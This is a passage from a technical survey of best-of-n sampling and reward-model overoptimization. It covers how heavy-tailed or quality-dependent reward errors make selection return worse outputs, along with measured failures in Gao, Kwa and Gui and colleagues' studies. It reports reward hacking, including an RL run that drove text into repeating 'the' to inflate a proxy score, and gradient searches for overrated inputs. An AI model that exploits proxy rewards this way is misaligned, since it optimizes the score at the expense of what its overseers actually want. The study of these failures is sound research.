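4. If V is above t − h(t), V supplies most of the score itself. The assumption about its lighter tail makes this negligible too.

If both tails are of Pareto type, the last assumption requires the index of V to exceed that of X by more than 1. Suppose instead that the indices are 2.5 for V and 2 for X. The probability that a score above t is due to V then falls like 1/√t, so nearly all top scores are due to error. But when V is responsible, it is about as large as t, so these rare cases raise the average of V by an amount that grows like √t. The average true value therefore grows without limit, even though most of the selected outputs are ordinary.

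Theorem 6 covers lighter errors. It again requires X and V to be independent and V to have a finite mean, but V must have no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) must approach 0 as t grows. The average of V given a score above t then grows without limit. Normal errors meet the condition on X. For example, an error above 9 standard deviations is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10. Exponential errors do not meet it because their ratio is constant.

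The proof compares outputs whose true value is below some level c with outputs whose true value is above c + 1. The first group needs an error at least one unit larger to reach the same score. As t grows, that extra unit becomes so improbable that the first group's share of the selection shrinks to zero. This happens for every c, so the average of V grows without bound.

### From a fixed cutoff to best-of-n

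Theorems 5 and 6 extend to best-of-n because best-of-n is equivalent to choosing a random cutoff rank and drawing an output from above it. For large n, the cutoff is almost certainly close to the top. Let g(c) be the average true value of outputs that rank above c. Under Theorem 5, g(c) approaches the base average as c approaches 1. The average true value under best-of-n is the average of g(c) over the random cutoff, so it also approaches the base average as n grows. Low cutoffs don't change this limit, because g is bounded and the probability of a low cutoff goes to zero. Under Theorem 6, the same argument shows that the average true value grows without limit. The argument requires continuous scores, which Theorem 5 guarantees by assuming that V has a density.

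For the earlier model with independent Pareto errors at α = 2 and 40 percent correct base answers, numerical integration gives:

| n | Average proxy score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 40.0% |
| 4 | 4.2 | 64.1% |
| 10 | 6.2 | 59.5% |
| 100 | 18.2 | 46.5% |
| 1,000 | 56.5 | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 178 | 40.6% |

Accuracy peaks at four draws and then declines gradually. Even at n = 1,000, best-of-n is slightly better than a single draw. Tilting by the same raw scores does much worse. If we allow scores up to t and let t increase, the tilt's accuracy approaches 40 percent at every β, however strong the penalty. Best-of-n approaches that level only as n grows.

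### Why accuracy rises once and then falls

Let Q(u) be the average true value of base outputs at rank u. Multiplying it by the best-of-n weight and integrating gives the average true value of the winner:

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u)·n·u^(n−1) du.

Gui and colleagues build their analysis on this identity, which Khalaf and colleagues had also used. The scores affect V(n) only through Q. As n grows, the integral depends on Q's values in an ever smaller interval near u = 1, so V(n) converges to the limit of Q(u) as u approaches 1.

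A second identity gives the effect of one more draw:

V(n + 1) − V(n) = ∫₀¹ u^n·(1 − u) dQ(u).

The factor u^n·(1 − u) is the probability that the best of the first n draws ranks below u and the next draw ranks above it. When this happens, the winner's rank moves past u, so the gain or loss from the new draw includes the change in Q at u. The factor is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so whether the 100th draw helps or hurts depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling around the 99th percentile.

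Gui and colleagues use this identity to prove that V(n) can't change direction more often than Q does. If Q never falls, neither does V(n). If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V(n) does the same, and its peak is at a finite n if Q is strictly decreasing near the top.

The proof is short when Q has a single peak, at rank u*. Dividing the effect of one more draw by (u*)^n doesn't change its sign. The gains come from ranks below u*, where (u/u*)^n shrinks as n grows, and the losses come from ranks above u*, where it increases. Once the losses outweigh the gains, they still do for every larger n, so it is optimal to stop at the first draw that doesn't help. For more complicated curves, the proof adapts Descartes' rule of signs, which bounds the number of positive roots of a polynomial by the number of sign changes in its coefficients.

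In the Pareto example, an answer with a score below 2 must be wrong, because correct answers have V = 1 and an error of at least 1. These scores make up the bottom 45 percent of ranks, so Q is 0 there. Q jumps to 84 percent at a score of 2, then declines toward 40 percent as the score increases. The table has a single peak because Q rises once and then falls.

The theorem applies to the average curve over many prompts as well as to the curve for a single prompt, but averaging can add turning points. If the curves for easy prompts peak at small n and those for hard prompts peak at large n, the average may have two peaks even though each curve has one.

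### Three kinds of independent error

Gui and colleagues then determine the top value of Q when V is bounded and the error is independent of it. The answer depends on the steepness of the error's log-density, by which they classify errors. If it approaches a limit λ far out in the tail, the outputs with extreme scores have the same distribution of V as the base distribution reweighted by exp(λV). For the running example with 40 percent correct answers, the three cases are:

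| Error | Limit of the steepness λ | Accuracy as n grows | Speed of approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | infinite | 100% | slower than any power of n |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 1 | 64% | exponential in n |
| Student-t with ν degrees of freedom | 0 | 40% | n^(−1/ν) |

The middle row is for errors with a Laplace distribution, which has an exponential tail on both sides. With Laplace errors of scale b, best-of-n ends at the same average as exponential tilting of the true value itself with β = b. It never exceeds that level or declines from it. Gui and colleagues show that V(n) never decreases for normal and Laplace errors, whatever the distribution of V, because both have a concave log-density, meaning one whose slope never increases. For every error density without this property, there is a two-valued V for which Q falls over part of its range.

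For heavy tails of Pareto type with index ν, they also derive the size of the remaining benefit:

V(n) − base average ≈ (ν + 1)·Γ(1 + 1/ν)·(variance of V) / sₙ,

where sₙ is the level that the error exceeds with probability 1/n. In the Pareto example, ν = 2, the variance of V is 0.24 and sₙ = √n, so the benefit is about 0.64/√n. At n = 100 the formula gives an accuracy of 46.4 percent, compared with the exact 46.5. The winner's score grows like n^(1/ν), while the steepness of the log-density at a score of s is about (ν + 1)/s. The benefit from selection therefore shrinks by the same factor by which the proxy score grows.

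The return is faster when ν is smaller. For Student-t errors and answers that are correct half the time, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best n is 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and 22 to 24 for five. Tripling the size of the errors barely changes these values. When errors are large compared with the range of V, the best n depends mostly on their tail index, and their size determines how high the peak is.

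Suppose errors are normal except for a share η of outputs, whose errors come from a Pareto-type distribution. For any positive η, however small, nearly all sufficiently high scores come from that share, so as n grows the steepness approaches zero and the average true value returns to its base level. The size of η affects only how large n must be for this to happen. The average true value differs from the purely normal case by at most (1 − (1 − η)^n) times the range of V.

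The earlier bound for reward models that differ only in the top δ of ranks has the same form, and Gui and colleagues show that this bound can't be improved. If Q differs by a constant amount throughout the top δ, then V(n) differs by exactly 1 − (1 − δ)^n times that amount. A fault confined to those ranks has almost no effect until n is near 1/δ, and has nearly its full effect once n is a few times 1/δ.

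### Simulations

Gui and colleagues tested these predictions on 162 simulated combinations of three distributions for V (uniform, two-valued and normal), nine kinds of error, and six correlations between U and V from 0.5 to 0.95. The errors were normal, Laplace, Student-t with 2.5 to 30 degrees of freedom, and one proportional to V. They simulated best-of-n 20,000 times for each combination, with n up to 512. They counted a downturn only if the drop from the peak to n = 512 was statistically significant.

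The uniform V fits the theory best, and the results for its 54 combinations matched the predictions:

| Error | Result up to n = 512, all six correlations |
|---|---|
| Normal | no downturn, highest at n = 512 |
| Laplace | no significant downturn, mostly a plateau |
| Student-t, 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom | downturn in every case |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | mixed |
| Student-t, 30 degrees of freedom | no downturn, highest at n = 512 |

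The last row shows that a simulation of this kind can stop long before the average true value declines. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom are heavy-tailed, so the average true value must eventually return to its base level. But the factor n^(−1/30) is still 0.81 at n = 512, whereas n^(−1/2.5) is down to 0.08.

A higher correlation between U and V delayed the downturn and made it smaller but did not remove it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and shrank the later drop from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of V. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak was at n = 128 and the drop was only 0.02. A reward model that is better in the usual sense of higher correlation therefore allows more draws before V starts to fall.

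Fewer combinations had a downturn when V was normal (17 of 54) than when it was uniform (24). A normal V has no maximum, so it can contribute to extreme scores itself, and the theory for bounded V does not apply.

Kwa and colleagues ran a smaller simulation, with 100 trials at each n up to 65,536. The true value V was either normal or Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom, and its standard deviation was twice that of the error X whenever X's was finite. With normal errors, the average true value rose over the whole range of n. They also tried three moderately heavy-tailed error distributions: log-normal, and Student-t with 3 and 5 degrees of freedom. In five of the six combinations of these with the two distributions of V, the average true value rose and then began to decline at around 100 or 1,000 draws. In the sixth, where V had 10 degrees of freedom and X had 5, it peaked only near the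 end of the range. With errors from a Lévy distribution, whose tail index is 0.5, selection did not clearly improve the true value at any n.

Theorem 5 does not cover one of the five declines, in which X is log-normal and V is Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom. A log-normal tail eventually falls faster than any power of t, so it is lighter than the Student-t tail. Sufficiently extreme scores therefore come from V, and the average true value must eventually rise again. The decline that Kwa and colleagues observed would be temporary, although the recovery might require an impractical number of draws. Over any practical range of n, the shape of the tails in that range matters more than their eventual behavior.

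### Noisier scores for worse outputs

If the errors are independent of the true value, the average true value may return to its base level as n grows, but it doesn't end below it. If the size of the errors depends on the true value, the average can end below the base level, even when the errors aren't heavy-tailed.

Suppose errors are normal with mean zero, but their standard deviation σ(v) depends on the true value v. Gui and colleagues prove that if V is bounded and σ is continuous with a single maximum, the average true value under best-of-n approaches the v that maximizes σ(v) as n grows. Given v, the log-density of an extreme score s contains the term −s²/(2σ(v)²), while v itself contributes a term proportional to s, which is much smaller. Extreme scores therefore come from the outputs with the noisiest scores, and best-of-n ends up selecting the worst outputs if theirs are the noisiest.

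They simulated this with 12 more combinations, in which V was uniform between −1.73 and 1.73. When better outputs had noisier scores, the average true value was highest at n = 512 at all six correlations. When worse outputs had noisier scores, it peaked between n = 4 and n = 32 and then fell significantly at the four lowest correlations. At the two highest, the decline came after n = 512. The largest drop was 1.94. Since V can't exceed 1.73, that drop must have ended below zero, the average of a random draw. In one of the four cases with a significant drop, the reward model ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly.

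In Kwa and colleagues' earlier example, where only outputs with V between −1 and 1 have errors, the average of V approaches 1 under best-of-n, as it did under exponential tilting. (They give the limit as 0. But among the outputs with errors, those with V near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score, so they dominate at the top.)

### Correct and incorrect answers as competitors

For problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* analyzes best-of-n by comparing the highest score among correct answers with the highest score among incorrect ones. If a share p of base answers is correct, n draws contain about np correct answers and n(1 − p) incorrect ones. Best-of-n returns a correct answer if the highest correct score exceeds the highest incorrect score. For large n, this depends on the upper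 tails of the two score distributions.

The effect of going from one draw to two depends on something else. It is positive exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. Ordinary tests of reward models measure this kind of pairwise accuracy. Combining the two conditions gives four typical patterns:

| More likely to win a random pair | Dominates the upper tail | Accuracy as n grows |
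|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Correct answers | rises toward 100% |
| Correct answer | Incorrect answers | rises, then falls toward 0 |
| Incorrect answer | Correct answers | falls, then rises toward 100% |
| Incorrect answer | Incorrect answers | falls toward 0 |

If both score distributions are normal, the one with the larger standard deviation dominates the upper tail, whatever the means. The second pattern therefore occurs when correct answers have a higher mean score (μc > μw) and incorrect ones a larger standard deviation (σw > σc). The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ·√(2 log n). Setting this equal for the two groups gives the turnover point

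n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

For example, if correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3, then n* = exp(1/0.18) ≈ 259. This estimate is very sensitive to the standard deviations. Changing 1.3 to 1.2 raises it to about 268,000, and changing 1.3 to 1.5 lowers it to about 7.

The paper cautions that n* marks where the two maxima become comparable, which need not be the best n, although it reports good agreement with the best n in its own simulations. In this example the two are far apart. With 40 percent correct base answers, numerical integration gives:

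| n | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 17 | 62% |
| 259 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 33% |

Accuracy peaks at about 17 draws and has fallen 7 points by n*. At 10,000 draws, best-of-n is less accurate than a random answer, even though every score in the model is normally distributed and errors average zero for both correct and incorrect answers.

The two groups can also have equally heavy tails, in which case accuracy approaches a level between 0 and 100 percent. According to the paper, this should be very rare, since for normal scores it requires identical distributions. With independent heavy-tailed errors, however, it is the usual outcome. Adding 1 to the score of every correct answer makes almost no difference far out in a Pareto tail, so each group produces the highest scores in proportion to its size. The probability that the winner is correct then approaches p, which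 is the return to the base average in Theorem 5.

A heavy-tailed score distribution is harmless if correct answers dominate the tail. Suppose 40 percent of answers are correct, and scores follow Pareto distributions with a minimum of 1, with α = 1.5 for correct answers and α = 2 for incorrect ones. An answer that scores 100 then has an 83 percent chance of being correct, and one that scores 10,000 has a 98 percent chance. Accuracy under best-of-n approaches 100 percent, but slowly. By the paper's result for such tails, the failure rate falls like n^(−1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many draws. A perfect selector would fail only if all n answers were wrong, which becomes exponentially rare as n grows.

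If we swap the two indices, an answer that scores 100 has an 8 percent probability of being correct, one that scores 10,000 has a probability below 1 percent, and accuracy approaches zero as n grows. The combined scores have a tail index of 1.5 in both cases, so estimating that index from unlabeled scores can't show whether more draws will help or hurt. That depends on whether the answers with extreme scores are correct, and finding out requires checking some of them.

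## Measured reward tails and measured best-of-n failures

Only experiments can settle whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors and whether best-of-n gets worse at practical values of n. Researchers measured this decline in best-of-n in 2022, two years before Kwa and colleagues examined reward tails.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the source of true value because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. They used the gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. In most of the experiments, a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model generated the answers. Best-of-n selected the answer with the highest proxy score, and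 that answer's gold score served as V.

They plotted the average gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence, after shifting the scores so that the base average was 0. The best-of-n curves fitted

average gold score = d·(a − b·d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the base level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For example, a curve that peaks at 100 draws would keep 92 percent of its best gain at 1,000 draws and 56 percent at 60,000, and would reach the base level at about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, so they had predicted the later part of the curve in advance.

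For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d·(a − b·log d), with different constants. It falls more gradually after its peak, reaching the base level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both in raising the gold score and in lowering it. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimize. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score, so its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

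The constant b shrank steadily as the proxy grew, so larger proxies allowed more optimization before the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

Independent normal errors never cause a decline, so the observed declines require either a different error distribution or errors that depend on the answer's quality. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the declines to selection pushing answers outside the range the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

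The proxy scores suggest, though only indirectly, that these declines happened without heavy-tailed scores. They eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL, as the highest of n normal scores does. Between 1,000 and 60,000 draws, the average highest score rises by about 30 percent if scores are normal, but becomes almost eight times as large if they have a Pareto tail with α = 2. The evidence is rough because no simple formula fitted the proxy scores well.

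The main weakness of the design is that the gold and proxy models have the same architecture and may share mistakes that people would notice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to DPO and similar methods, measuring quality by win rates as judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

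### Score tails in open reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked at the tails of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha.

| Reward model | Texts | Shape of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | close to normal |
| Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens | upper tail heavier than normal, otherwise ambiguous |
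| Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, written by Llama 2 7B-chat | close to normal, with a longer lower tail |

Kwa and colleagues also used the Hill estimator, which divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. With a Pareto tail, the estimate should settle near 1/α over a range of k. It never settled for the Llama texts. For Starling on random tokens, it was about 0.20 over part of the plot, which would mean α = 5, but it fluctuated over the rest. They consider this compatible with a light tail, and they give more weight to the Llama texts because random tokens are not a realistic base distribution.

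The Hill estimator is poorly suited to reward models because their scores have no natural zero. A score of 12 above a threshold of 10 contributes log 1.2, or 0.18, to the average. If we add 90 to every score and to the threshold, the same answer contributes only 0.02.

Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring inputs to Starling with an algorithm that uses the model's gradients to choose token replacements. The best input scored 2.24, compared with −0.33 for the base model, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Suppose a policy returns this input 1 percent of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model. Its KL divergence is

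0.01 × (1,339.7 + log 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats,

and its average score rises by only 0.01 × 2.57 ≈ 0.026. (The paper prints two of these signs incorrectly, but its results match this calculation.) The gain is about 0.002 points per nat. In the earlier Pareto example, shifting probability to the extreme tail gained about 1,900 points per nat. The two score scales aren't comparable, but the search clearly found nothing like the cheap, enormous errors that the theorem about KL penalties requires.

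Kwa and colleagues conclude that open reward models seem to have light tails. They acknowledge that they could not search all of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences and that a stronger algorithm might find higher scores. They also tested only two models, both small by current standards.

They then tested whether training would exploit a heavy-tailed error. They treated a reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. They trained a Pythia 1B model on the sum with reinforcement learning, while the software adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later it consisted largely of that word, and the proxy score passed one billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this. The model could also raise the error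 gradually, one word at a time, which is much easier than finding a single rare output with an enormous score.

In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) also found light upper tails in the scores of a newer reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2. They used it to score 5,000 completions of each of two partial solutions by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A normal curve fitted to all the scores gave R² values of 0.985 and 0.971. A truncated normal curve fitted to only the top 20 percent fit better, with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999. They repeated the tail fit for nine other partial solutions, whose scores as a whole were far from normal.

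These R² values are weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from plots of sorted scores against the corresponding quantiles of the fitted curve, and two increasing sequences usually correlate strongly. Even exponential scores would give an R² of about 0.97 against a truncated normal curve. The fits still favor a normal tail, at least down to about 1 completion in 5,000.

Li and colleagues use the fitted tail to predict the highest score that many more completions would produce, then draw most of their completions from the partial solution with the highest prediction. This achieved higher reward scores than best-of-n with the same number of completions, but they measured success by that same score and did not report whether more answers were correct. The prediction depends heavily on how widely a partial solution's scores vary, so if that variation comes from reward errors, the method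 will favor the partial solutions that the reward model scores least reliably. They leave such errors to future work.

### From score tails to error tails

Both studies measured the tails of the score U, while the theory concerns the error X. If V lies between 0 and 1, any error above t comes with a score above t, so the upper tail of the errors can't be heavier than that of the scores. Light-tailed scores are then good evidence of light-tailed errors within the sampled range. If V is unbounded, heavy tails in V and X could cancel in the sum, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely.

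Best-of-n can fail even with light tails, as in the previous section's example with normal scores. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the declines of 2022 happened because error and true value were dependent. They also mention another possible explanation, that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors while open ones do not. But proxy scores grew slowly in the 2022 experiments, which counts against that explanation.

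When every answer is either right or wrong, the tail of the reward error can in principle be measured directly, because a wrong answer's error is its score. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above t. Far out in the tail, the slope of this plot distinguishes light, exponential and heavy tails, as the slope of the log-density does. On their main set of real answers, which has only 32 per prompt, they instead measured how often the top-ranked answers were correct.

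### Accuracy among the top-ranked answers

Their statistic, the tail excess, is the average true value in the top share of ranks minus the average over all ranks. With Q(u) the average true value at rank u, the tail excess above a cutoff τ is

1/(1 − τ) × ∫ Q(u) du − average of V, with the integral running from τ to 1.

The tail excess is the accuracy of the four highest-scoring answers minus the accuracy of all 32 answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. It equals the accuracy a quantilizer would gain over a random choice by drawing from the top eighth. If it is negative, the highest-scoring answers are wrong more often than the 32 answers overall. Like the best-of-n weights, it depends on the reward scores only through their ranks.

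The answers came from PPE, a public collection that Frick and colleagues released in 2024 for evaluating reward models. Four language models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, generated answers for five benchmarks: MATH, GPQA (science questions), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge questions), MBPP+ (short Python programs) and IFEval (instruction following). Each benchmark has about 500 prompts. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, which gives 65 pairs of benchmark and reward model.

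The tail excess was positive in 59 of the 65 pairs. The six negative ones were all on MBPP+:

| Reward model | Answer pairs ranked correctly | Tail excess | Best n | Loss of accuracy from best n to n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
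| InternLM2-7B | 45% | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 39% | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

Only Eurus-7B had a statistically supported rise followed by a fall. For the last four models in the table, choosing between two draws was already worse than taking one. This is because they rank fewer than half of all pairs correctly, as the previous section explains. They score wrong programs above correct ones over a large part of the ranking, whereas independent heavy-tailed errors reduce accuracy toward the base rate as n grows. Size doesn't prevent the problem, since one of the models has 340 billion parameters.

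The wrong programs with top scores were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to parse and to define the required function, but they less often contained examples or assertions. Gui and colleagues caution that these correlations do not show what the reward models responded to. The failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus-7B's tail excess was +0.130 on programs by Llama 3 8B and −0.127 on programs by Claude 3 Haiku, and the tail excess of each of the other five reward models also changed sign between writers. A limit on n that is safe for one language model may therefore be unsafe for another.

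### More draws on mathematics problems

Gui and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generate up to 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, and scored the answers with four reward models. When the reward models received both question and answer, none of the eight curves had a statistically supported decline. Yu and colleagues did measure a decline on GSM8K, but they used a different language model, a different reward model and up to 512 draws.

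In a second set of runs, the reward models received only the answer, without the question. One of the eight curves declined clearly: for Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 0.060 lower at n = 256 (95 percent interval 0.032 to 0.088). The tail excess in the top 1 percent was +0.054 with the question and −0.031 without it.

Two controls suggest that the missing question doesn't fully explain the decline. When a note saying the question was omitted took its place in the usual conversation format, the tail excess was +0.049 and the decline was no longer significant. The decline was also not significant when each answer came with the wrong question. In the failing runs, the answer stood alone as if a user had written it, and this change of format may have contributed to the reward model's errors. The top-ranked answers in those runs were shorter than the rest and less often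 contained a marked final answer, so the decline did not come from favoring longer answers.

After three or four draws, the effect of another draw depends mostly on how accuracy changes around the 75th to 80th percentile of scores. The peak at such a small n therefore shows that the ranking starts to go wrong within the ordinary range of scores, far from the rare outliers that heavy-tail theory describes.

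### Using the tail excess to limit n

To test whether the tail excess can help choose n in advance, Gui and colleagues split the PPE prompts for each of the 65 pairs in half. If the tail excess in one half was negative, they set n to the value between 1 and 32 that had worked best on that half. Otherwise they kept n = 32. They measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the test, for a total of 130 tests.

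A limit chosen on one half reliably improved accuracy on the other in nine of the 130 tests, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA. To compare possible warning signs, they calculated how often each would rank a randomly chosen test from these nine as riskier than one from the remaining 121:

| Warning sign | Ranks the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 98.3% |
| Low accuracy on pairs of answers | 97.2% |
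| Wide spread among the highest scores | 35.5% |

The first two are too close to separate with so few positive cases. In these data, the ordinary measure of a reward model's quality would have worked about as well as the new one. The spread of the highest scores did worse than chance, which fits the previous section's point that one can't tell from unlabeled scores whether more draws will help or hurt.

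Compared with always using 32 draws, the rule raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points on average over the 65 pairs, and by 9.2 points over the six with a negative tail excess. For some of those six the best limit was n = 1, which means ignoring the reward model.

### Errors rarer than 1 in n

A pool of n answers per prompt contains almost no information about errors much rarer than 1 in n. Suppose that for every prompt one output in 10,000 is wrong and outscores everything else. The bound derived earlier limits the effect of such outputs on accuracy to 0.3 percentage points at n = 32 and 2.5 points at n = 256. The second figure is smaller than the margin of error on the MATH-500 decline. With 10,000 draws, best-of-n would return one of these outputs 63 percent of the time.

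Combining prompts is of limited help in detecting these errors. The MATH-500 pool has 128,000 answers, so it would contain about 13 such errors, but nearly all would belong to different problems. Each would appear as a single wrong answer in first place, indistinguishable by rank from a narrow mistake. Large errors might show up in the raw scores, so the scores are worth examining as well as the ranks.

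Samples of scores have a similar limit. If none of 16,000 texts is badly overrated, then with 95 percent confidence such texts make up less than about 1 in 5,300 of the base distribution. Best-of-100 would then return one at most 1.9 percent of the time, which may be acceptable, but best-of-5,000 could return one more than half the time.

The gradient search by Kwa and colleagues explored much rarer outputs. The best input it found has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under Llama, so no feasible number of draws would produce it. An output with a probability of one in a million is too rare to detect with these samples, but a very large best-of-n run could find it. A search that starts from high-scoring inputs and ignores their probability is also unlikely to find such an output.

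## Rules that soften the maximum or stop early

Errors rarer than 1 in n are hard to detect in advance, so several researchers have instead tried to make best-of-n less vulnerable to them. Some rules occasionally choose a lower-scoring draw, while others randomize the number of draws or stop early.

All of these rules still cap the weights. The best-of-n cap of n applies to any way of choosing among n draws. If the number of draws varies but stopping depends only on the draws so far, the cap is the average number of draws. This follows from Wald's identity, which implies that the expected number of times an output is drawn equals its base probability times the average number of draws. The rules differ in whether they depend on the size of a score.

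### Soft best-of-n

In 2025, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues proposed soft best-of-n, which draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(U/β). Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive this choice by maximizing the average proxy score over the pool plus β times the entropy of the choice, a measure of how evenly it is spread. (They write β for the inverse of the β used here.)

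To find the weight of an output y, let S be the sum of exp(U/β) over n − 1 fresh draws. Each of the n positions in the pool is equally likely to hold y, so

w(y) = n × average over pools of exp(U(y)/β) / (exp(U(y)/β) + S).

The fraction is always below 1, so the weight is below n. As β approaches zero, the fraction for the highest score approaches 1 and the rule becomes best-of-n. As n grows at a fixed β, the denominator divided by n approaches Z, the base average of exp(U/β), if Z is finite. The weight then approaches exp(U(y)/β)/Z, which is full exponential tilting.

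The earlier example, with one corrupted output in 1,000, illustrates this for extreme errors. Clean outputs score between 0 and 1, corrupted ones score M, and β is 0.1. The table gives the probability of returning a corrupted output.

| n | Best-of-n | Soft, M = 1.5 | Soft, M = 10 | Soft, using ranks as scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.9% | 9.5% | 0.9% |
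| 1,000 | 63% | 42% | 63% | 1.0% |
| no limit | 100% | 60% | 100% | 1.0% |

At n = 9, the rule picks a corrupted output that scores 1.5 in more than 99 percent of the pools that contain it. The rule is safe only because such an output rarely appears in a pool. Softening the choice adds almost no protection, and in pools without corrupted outputs it lowers the average true value from 0.90 for best-of-9 to about 0.85 for soft best-of-9.

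The last column is different because no rank exceeds 1. Even at n = 1,000, the rule returns a corrupted output only 1 percent of the time, and its average true value is about 0.89, compared with 0.37 for best-of-1,000. Best-of-31 does better, at 0.94, but choosing n = 31 requires knowing how common the corrupted outputs are.

With continuous heavy-tailed scores, the effect of softening disappears as n grows. For a Pareto tail with α = 2, the average gap between the two highest scores is about 9 at n = 100 and 89 at n = 10,000. Once the gap is many times β, the rule nearly always selects the top-scoring output. If the errors are independent and the true value is bounded, the average true value therefore returns to its base level, as it does under best-of-n. For exponential scores the average gap is the same at every n, and for normal scores it slowly shrinks, so softening still has an effect.

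### A regret bound for soft selection

Aminian and colleagues analyze soft best-of-n after converting both the proxy score and the true value to ranks, which removes any heavy tail. They bound the regret, the difference between the highest possible average true value and the one that the rule achieves. Let p* be the base probability of the truly best outputs and p̂ that of the outputs with the highest proxy score. In the notation used here, their bound is

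regret ≤ √ε·(1/√p̂ + 1/√p*) + √(2·log(1 + (1/p̂ − 1)/n)) + β·log(1/p*).

The error measure ε is β times the logarithm of the base average of exp(D²/β), where D is the difference between an output's true and proxy ranks. It is close to the mean squared error for large β and approaches the largest squared error as β goes to zero. More softening therefore reduces the first term and increases the third. With p* = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third term is already 0.46. The second term comes from having only n draws.

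For best-of-n, the third term disappears and ε is the largest squared error. Aminian and colleagues conclude that soft best-of-n can have the smaller bound when the proxy has errors, and that best-of-n has the smaller bound when the proxy has none. A smaller bound on the loss doesn't prove that the loss itself is smaller.

The bound is also uninformative for rare, badly overrated outputs. Suppose a share δ of outputs has the highest proxy rank but the lowest true rank. The mean squared error is then at least about δ, and p̂ equals δ, so √ε × 1/√p̂ is at least about 1 however small δ is. But regret cannot exceed 1 in any case, because ranks lie between 0 and 1. The cap of n makes these errors harmless at small n, but the bound does not use it.

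In their experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Olmo-2 model answered prompts from AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers. Another language model judged how harmless each answer was. The researchers used 256 answers per prompt to convert reward scores to ranks, then compared a strong reward model (ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters) with a weaker one (Beaver, 7 billion). With the weaker model, harmlessness fell at large n under best-of-n, and softening reduced the decline. The effect was small, since harmlessness scores stayed roughly between 0.48 and 0.52. With the strong model, they rose above 0.8.

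### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and β. Khalaf and colleagues propose a rule with only one, Best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number K from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, then runs best-of-n with n = K + 1. Averaging the best-of-n weights over K gives

w(u) = average of (K + 1)·u^K = (μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)).

The largest weight is μ + 1, at u = 1. This is also the average number of draws, though a single run may make more. The rule uses only ranks, so it ignores the size of an error, as best-of-n does.

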